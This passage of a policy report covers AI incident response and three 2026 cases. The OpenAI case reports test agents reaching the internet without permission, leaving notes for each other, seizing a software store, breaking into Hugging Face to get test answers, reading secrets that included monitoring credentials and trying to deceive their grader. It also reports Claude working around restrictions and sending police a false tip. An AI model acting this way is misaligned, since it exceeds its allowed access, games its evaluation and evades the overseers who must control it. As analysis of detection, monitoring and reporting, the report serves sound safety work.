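If a model is running on machines in several countries, several governments have to act. Officials in RAND Europe's exercises found that they couldn't negotiate fast enough. Chatham House suggests that states draft agreements now and leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement and who pays, until they bring the agreements into force. International bodies could also prepare procedures that don't need a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, for example, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to a financial shock caused by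 AI.

### Public warning

A government can send a warning to every phone in an area without help from an AI company. The American and British alert systems do this, and they work best with a simple instruction such as "boil your water". But only the developer can tell its users which product has failed, or show them a message inside that product.

People will also ask chatbots what is happening. Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026) covers a report that recommends showing prominent warnings when users ask about an unfolding crisis and using chatbots to spread accurate official information. This could work well in a flood, but it is riskier when the model answering may be the one that has failed. The plan should therefore let the developer replace the model's answers with a fixed message written by people.

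American officials probably couldn't force a company to publish their message, because the Constitution limits the government's power to compel companies to speak. But officials and the company can agree on the wording in advance. The message should be useful even if nobody knows the cause, as in "Go to St Mary's for emergency care; City Hospital can't process blood tests." The plan also needs a second way to reach people, such as local radio, in case the attack has disrupted phone networks.

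### Recovery and review

Recovery includes deciding whether to turn the model back on. Under American law the developer usually decides, and it also loses the most from a delay. A plan can use a contract to give part of that decision to someone outside the company. The developer can agree beforehand to keep the model off until it passes a particular test, which the outside party runs.

Governments have money for repairs, but the rules are poorly suited to AI disasters. Federal law defines a "major disaster" as a natural catastrophe, or a fire, flood or explosion from any cause. A blackout caused by software might count only as an "emergency", for which federal aid is limited to $5 million unless the president approves more. The Homeland Security Secretary can also declare a significant cyber incident and draw on a fund to which Congress committed $100 million over five years, though that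 would cover little of the cost if three states lost power in January.

After an incident, an independent body has to find out what happened. *A proposal for an incident regime* recommends giving a government agency the legal right to examine the model, some of its inner workings, and the developer's technical records. No US federal agency has that right specifically for AI incidents. The Cyber Safety Review Board began investigating major hacks in 2022 but couldn't compel anyone to give evidence, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. British ministers can set up a public inquiry with the power to demand documents and witnesses, but the Covid-19 Inquiry took two years to publish its first report. The Cabinet Office wants lessons from AI near misses much sooner than that.

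The company has to keep the evidence. Engineers may want to wipe an infected machine as soon as possible, so the plan should tell them to copy its disks and logs first, unless the delay would endanger someone.

### The companies' own plans

In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other organisations warned in an open letter that there were only months left to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, the signatories called on frontier developers to give defenders access to their most capable models for responding to major incidents, and to provide significant funding, training and hands-on support, especially to companies that run critical infrastructure.

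This kind of help could matter a great deal to a small water company with one computer specialist. But Axios notes that the signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines or amounts, so the company can't rely on OpenAI sending engineers when it writes its plan. It would need a contract that states who will come, how soon, and how the developer will check, even at night, that a caller asking for a more powerful model is a defender and not an attacker.

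Curi reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were also privately rehearsing the political aftermath of a catastrophe. They expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, power or water, and assume that Democrats would then try to shut down AI quickly. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months. The companies are testing worst-case scenarios, but they are concentrating on educating members of Congress because they want to influence the laws that would follow.

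An OpenAI spokesperson replied that teams at the company "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", but that the company doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

It is fair to object that when companies rehearse their lobbying, they are protecting themselves first. A hospital without power gains nothing from a developer's talking points. Executives who believe that a disaster is likely within a year could also spend the time making it less likely, or support stricter rules before it happens. But preparing to lobby doesn't mean that a company neglects the practical response, and OpenAI's halt system is a real safeguard. Members of Congress who must write a law in a hurry would also benefit from understanding AI beforehand, though preferably not only from the companies they would be regulating.

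Outsiders could judge a company's plan better by looking for steps that would hurt its business, such as stopping a profitable model before anyone has proved harm, or telling customers about a fault the press hasn't found.

### An invented plan for the first 72 hours

Players in the invented half-day exercise had to decide who stops a model on another company's machines, who gets a warning, and who approves a restart. The plan below gives one set of answers for the same incident. An unreleased model has started programs on a cloud company's machines, and a hospital group also uses some of those machines. The timeline starts at 2 a.m. on a Wednesday.

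| Hours | Trigger | Owner and step | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The cloud company finds programs that none of the developer's staff started. | The cloud company's security chief rings the developer's duty manager. | After 10 minutes without an answer, she rings the deputy. After 20, she blocks the account from starting anything new. |
| 0.5 | Records show that the model started the programs. | The duty manager halts the model on the developer's machines. | If the halt fails, data-centre staff disconnect the machines by hand. |
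| 1 | The duty manager has given the halt order, whether or not it worked. | The duty manager rings CISA. | If nobody answers within 15 minutes, he rings the FBI. |
| 1.5 | The programs are still running at the cloud company. | The security chief gives the hospital group one hour to change over to paper. | If the group's director doesn't answer, she rings the hospitals' own switchboards. |
| 2.5 | The hour ends, or the programs reach another customer. | The security chief switches off the machines and has staff copy the disks. | If the machines ignore the command, staff cut their power. |
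| 4 | CISA confirms that the incident affects more than one organisation. | CISA's duty officer leads a joint call with the FBI, the health department and the Commerce Department's AI centre. | If CISA can't lead, the FBI does until the White House names somebody else. |
| 8 | Investigators have a technical trace of the programs. | CISA sends it to other cloud companies and AI developers. | If CISA is slow, the developer sends it to its rivals through the Frontier Model Forum. |
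| 12 | Any hospital has turned patients away. | The health department tells the public where to go. | If phone alerts fail, local radio stations read out the message. |
| 48 | Nobody has seen a new program for 24 hours. | The developer gives the Commerce Department's centre its logs and access to the model. | If it refuses, the FBI asks a court for a warrant. |
| 60 | The chief executive asks to restart the model. | The centre's head of testing runs the test that both sides agreed on in advance. | If the model fails or the test isn't finished, the model stays off. |
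| 72 | New York's deadline is about to pass. | The developer's lawyer files the written report. | If facts are missing, she files what the company knows and lists the gaps. |

Most of these steps depend on agreements rather than laws. The cloud company's contract with the hospital group needs a clause that lets the company switch off shared machines, and the hospital group should negotiate for the hour's warning. The test before a restart also needs a contract, which the developer should sign well before a launch date makes the delay expensive. The FBI's warrant may be harder to get than the table suggests, because agents would have to persuade a judge that there was probably evidence of a crime, and a model's unexplained behaviour may not be a crime.

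The hour's warning is the hardest choice in the plan. It protects patients but gives the programs more time to spread. Planners could ask the hospital group to practise switching to paper until it takes 20 minutes, then shorten the warning.

The plan would fail early if the model had copied its weights to machines that neither company controlled, because the halt at half an hour would not contain those copies. In that case, the duty manager should stop following the table and ring CISA again. The plan should put this instruction and CISA's number on its first page.

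## How detection and reporting worked in the incidents of 2026

The invented plan allows about an hour between finding that a model has escaped and calling the government. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. A week after the break-in ended, OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then.

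### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release. In a closed test environment with some safeguards switched off, the models worked as agents, carrying out long series of actions by themselves. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. Agents that were stuck went looking for the answers. They got onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions, and broke into its systems. They ran their own programs on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

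| Date (UTC) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission and left notes for each other in a shared software store. | A team inside OpenAI saw some of this. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about the research network. | On-call staff traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that it could continue. |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashed the software store. Staff found that agents had taken control of it, rebuilt it and restarted the tests. | OpenAI's security responders |
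| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet. | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | Hugging Face, which didn't know whose agents they were |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack and said it had told law enforcement. | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. | |
| 19 July | A new alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. | OpenAI's security responders |
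| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face. | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its part in the attack. | The public |

OpenAI made the connection almost by accident. Its staff had found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled some because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drew this account from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. He dates OpenAI's earlier enquiry to 16 July, but 17 July is probably right because it comes from the written report, which is later and more detailed.

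Early press coverage, such as *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* (Stimson, 2026), put the delay at about a week. According to OpenAI's own account, the company recognised its part in the attack nine days after the intrusion began, but there had been earlier signs. It had received an alert about the same test 22 days before it stopped the runs on 19 July, and one of its teams had seen agents breaking the rules almost eight weeks before. In September, a Reuters story carried by CNA, *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), reported that agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May. OpenAI's report had described some use of those accounts in May, and said there was no evidence connecting it to the July attack.

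### Who told the FBI

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, states that the company had already reported the attack to law enforcement, so it did so at most five days after the intrusion began. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI alerted Hugging Face, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*. The exact date of that contact doesn't seem to be public, and the FBI declined to comment.

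An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but wouldn't say what they were. The technical report later confirmed most of Reuters' dates, but Reuters wrote that the two companies didn't communicate about the hack until around 20 July, which leaves out OpenAI's enquiry as a customer three days earlier.

OpenAI's description of its initial response names Hugging Face, the maker of the software store, the security firm CrowdStrike, and two research organisations that reviewed the models' behaviour, but no government agency. OpenAI may have contacted one anyway, but nothing in the public record suggests that the government first learned of the incident from OpenAI. In most planning for AI emergencies, the developer is the government's first source.

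The law might not have required OpenAI to notify officials. Nobody was hurt, so the attack may have fallen outside California's definition of a critical incident. Europe's rules may not cover a model that a company uses only internally (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*).

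### Why the early warnings didn't stop the tests

The alert on 27 June worked, and staff correctly traced it to the hacking test. They then had to judge whether this mattered. Agents that are supposed to be hacking will look suspicious to a security tool, so an on-call engineer who stopped every test that set off an alarm would stop many of them.

The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. By then, responders knew that someone or something had gained an administrator's powers over the software store. They blocked the route, cancelled the agents' login details and rebuilt the service, as a security team should after a break-in. But the agents were still there, with the same impossible tasks, and were back on the internet by 00:06 on 8 July. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders handling the incident didn't know about the agents' notes to each other or why they mattered, although the team that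 had seen the notes in May could have told them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* admits that the company, too, at first saw the attack on Hugging Face mainly as a security issue. This distinction matters in practice because a security team looks for the vulnerability and fixes it, while someone who studies model behaviour would ask why the agents tried to get out and whether they would try again.

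On 6 July, the day after it found the compromised service, OpenAI also reported the underlying flaw to the software's maker. Security researchers have reported flaws to software makers for decades, so everyone involved knew what to do, but nobody had an equally familiar routine for reporting that the models were misbehaving.

On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first order to stop. During that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. At 17:34, three minutes before staff began stopping the runs, one agent solved its original task.

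Weekend timing may have hindered the response. All three alerts (27 June, 5 July and 19 July) came on weekends, as did the start of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't blame weekend staffing, but Hugging Face said afterwards that it had improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week".

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) introduces a rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. On 19 July, the rule would have led to a pause at about 12:35, two hours before the agents read the secrets. It might also have reversed the decision of 27 June, because staff knew at the time that the alert was real. But the rule would have applied only if somebody had rated the alert as one of the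 most severe, and a scan of the internal network during a hacking test might not have qualified.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring software, which reads the reasoning that models write as they work, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI already used this software on many training runs before July, but not on these tests. The estimate is plausible because the agents were very open in their reasoning. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident closely, and the software may do worse on behaviour that nobody has studied yet.

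OpenAI took longer to find every copy of the research model than to stop the test. It reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models, but then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI's newer halt system is fast, but staff still have to know a job exists before they can stop it.

The company is also writing down which model behaviour staff must escalate, who may stop a run, who tells the affected parties, and who approves a restart. It paused some training of its newest models over the summer. These changes are sensible, and outside planners had been asking for most of them since at least 2024.

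### False tips and visa applications

The incidents Anthropic disclosed in October caused much less damage but involved a longer delay. On 9 October the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and in the company's own work. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

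One model under test sent visa applications to the State Department's live website, and Anthropic told the department. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police treated the tip as spam. When they learned what had happened, they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (both October 2026).

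Anthropic called the impact minimal. That seems fair for a message that ended up as spam, but it doesn't answer the police's complaint. Anthropic had no control over whether detectives believed the tip. If the tip had named a real person and sounded convincing, detectives could have spent two months investigating that person because of something a language model wrote.

The two months also cover two different failures, slow detection and slow reporting, and the police complained about both. If Anthropic took seven weeks to find the tip and one to report it, the company needs better monitoring. If it found the tip quickly and spent most of the time deciding what to say, it needs a rule about whom to tell.

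Detection was probably the larger problem, because nothing broke as it did when OpenAI's agents crashed a service and set off alarms. A model that fills in a form on a public website looks much like a model doing its job. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a safeguard, added after earlier incidents, that checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it, or getting onto the internet unexpectedly. If so, the safeguard blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It may not detect a model that has permission to browse and uses it to send the police a false tip.

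Developers can search old records for such cases, which is thorough but slow. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a separate search, which found models that had attacked real systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but an error had connected their test to the internet. One model had attacked the same company's website in four runs. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected. Such searches let a company warn victims and apologise to them, but they come much too late to limit the harm from a fast-moving incident.

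After the October disclosure, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This stops the tests from reaching police websites even if monitoring misses an attempt. It also makes the tests less realistic, since customers will use Claude on the real internet and Anthropic still has to find out how it behaves there.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded the same day by demanding immediate reports. Such a rule might not have helped Philadelphia, because Anthropic would still have had to notice the tip first, and an official in Washington would then have had to pass the report on to the city's police.

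### The weaknesses in cryptography

The third case began when Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They announced the findings on 5 December 2026 in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They told the US government before they told the public, named no algorithms, and are keeping their methods secret.

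The public part of the process took less than a week. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards, designed to withstand quantum computers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). The agency saw no immediate threat. The companies also said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses didn't affect the newer standards. Both companies brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027. The most important step was the companies' report to officials, but it isn't clear when either company made its discovery or how long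 it waited before reporting it.

This case went better for several reasons. The models had produced a piece of mathematics for people to read, so nobody had to notice an escape or search millions of records. No victim needed to be notified, so the companies had time to decide in what order to tell people. They could also follow the custom OpenAI had followed with the software flaw in July, which is to tell whoever can organise the repair and keep the details private until it is done. It was also fairly obvious whom to tell, because the US government has agencies whose job is to protect codes.

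The companies also had more incentive to report weaknesses in cryptography than to report an escaped agent, which is embarrassing and may lead to a subpoena. Finding such weaknesses shows how capable a company's models are. Because two companies had found them separately, neither could assume that a hostile state wouldn't do the same. The October demand may have encouraged them to go to the government early, but they had good reasons to do so without it.

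The public notice was less orderly. For three days, network operators had urgent advice from the NSA but no explanation from the companies. Anthropic had also published research on 30 November about a different kind of cryptography, which the newer standards use. The British agency had to explain that the two discoveries were separate, and NIST, the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. Readers who confused the two discoveries might have concluded that the recommended replacement had failed. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, according to Bloomingbit.

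Naming the weak algorithms would have helped a bank decide which systems to replace first, but it would also have shown attackers where to look. Since a tested replacement already exists, withholding the names seems right for now. But withholding them leaves other governments dependent on what Washington decides to tell them. Britain got a briefing and could then reassure its public in its own name, but it isn't clear how many other countries could do the same.

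### The three cases side by side

| | Hugging Face | Claude on real websites | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company found out | A security alert, after weeks of missed signs | Its own investigation | Research staff testing models |
| Time to detection | 9 days from the start of the attack, and almost 8 weeks from the first signs to the first stops | About 2 months for the police tip, including the time to report it | Not public |
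| First known outside recipient | Hugging Face | Not clear, but Anthropic told the State Department itself | The US government |
| Who first told the government about the harm or danger | The victim | The developer | The developers |
| Public notice by the developer | 1 day after it made the connection | 9 October, for actions that included one in July | 3 days after the NSA's public advice |

Once OpenAI's staff understood what their agents had done, they told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. New York's 72-hour deadline would not have made these disclosures any earlier if it had run from that point. It could have done so only if it had run from the alert of 27 June or the observations in May, when staff didn't think they had an incident to report. A shorter deadline alone is therefore not enough, and legislators who want earlier warnings need to define "incident" so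 that an on-call engineer will recognise one.

The December case is weak evidence that companies have learned to report well. The incident was easier to report than the earlier ones, and two months of official pressure had come in between. All three cases involved just two companies, and outsiders know about them because a victim or a developer spoke up. The table wouldn't include an incident that everyone involved kept quiet about.

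None of the three incidents was a catastrophe. Nobody is known to have died, and hospitals, phones and power kept working. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive the software that graded their answers, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. Responders could have much less information if a model did hide its actions from people, or if a criminal were using one.

### What the exercises had foreseen

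Planners had foreseen much of the Hugging Face incident. As in Wasil and colleagues' 2024 scenario, some of the developer's staff saw early signs of trouble, but the warning didn't reach the people who needed it. Like the players in RAND's *Robot Insurgency*, Hugging Face didn't know who was behind the attack. It took at least four days to find out, although it could contain the intruders without knowing. Security experts had also warned for years that AI models would one day carry out complicated attacks by themselves, as Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) notes.

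The agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a test, a stranger motive than any that players had considered. They stated this aim in their written reasoning. Some continued for days after they had an answer that would have earned full marks, because they wrongly assumed that the marking software would also check how they had got it.

OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. Agents in separate tests were supposed to be unaware of each other, but they divided up the work and shared what they found. One initially held back on the grounds that it shouldn't harm a real company, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part. The published exercises don't seem to have included anything like this. It complicates a plan that tells a duty manager to stop "the model", because stopping the agents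 in one test may leave others running.

The published exercises don't seem to have anticipated either of the other two cases. Designers of catastrophe scenarios have little reason to write about a small model that sends the police a false tip. Their scenarios also tend to begin with an attack, whereas the cryptography case began with a warning and no attacker. Officials had a remedy ready only because they had spent years preparing for quantum computers.

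Epstein's nine games have already used the Hugging Face break-in as a scenario. The decision of 27 June would make a good, cheap exercise by itself. Organisers could phone a developer's on-call engineer on a Saturday, describe the alert without mentioning Hugging Face, and ask whether the test should continue.
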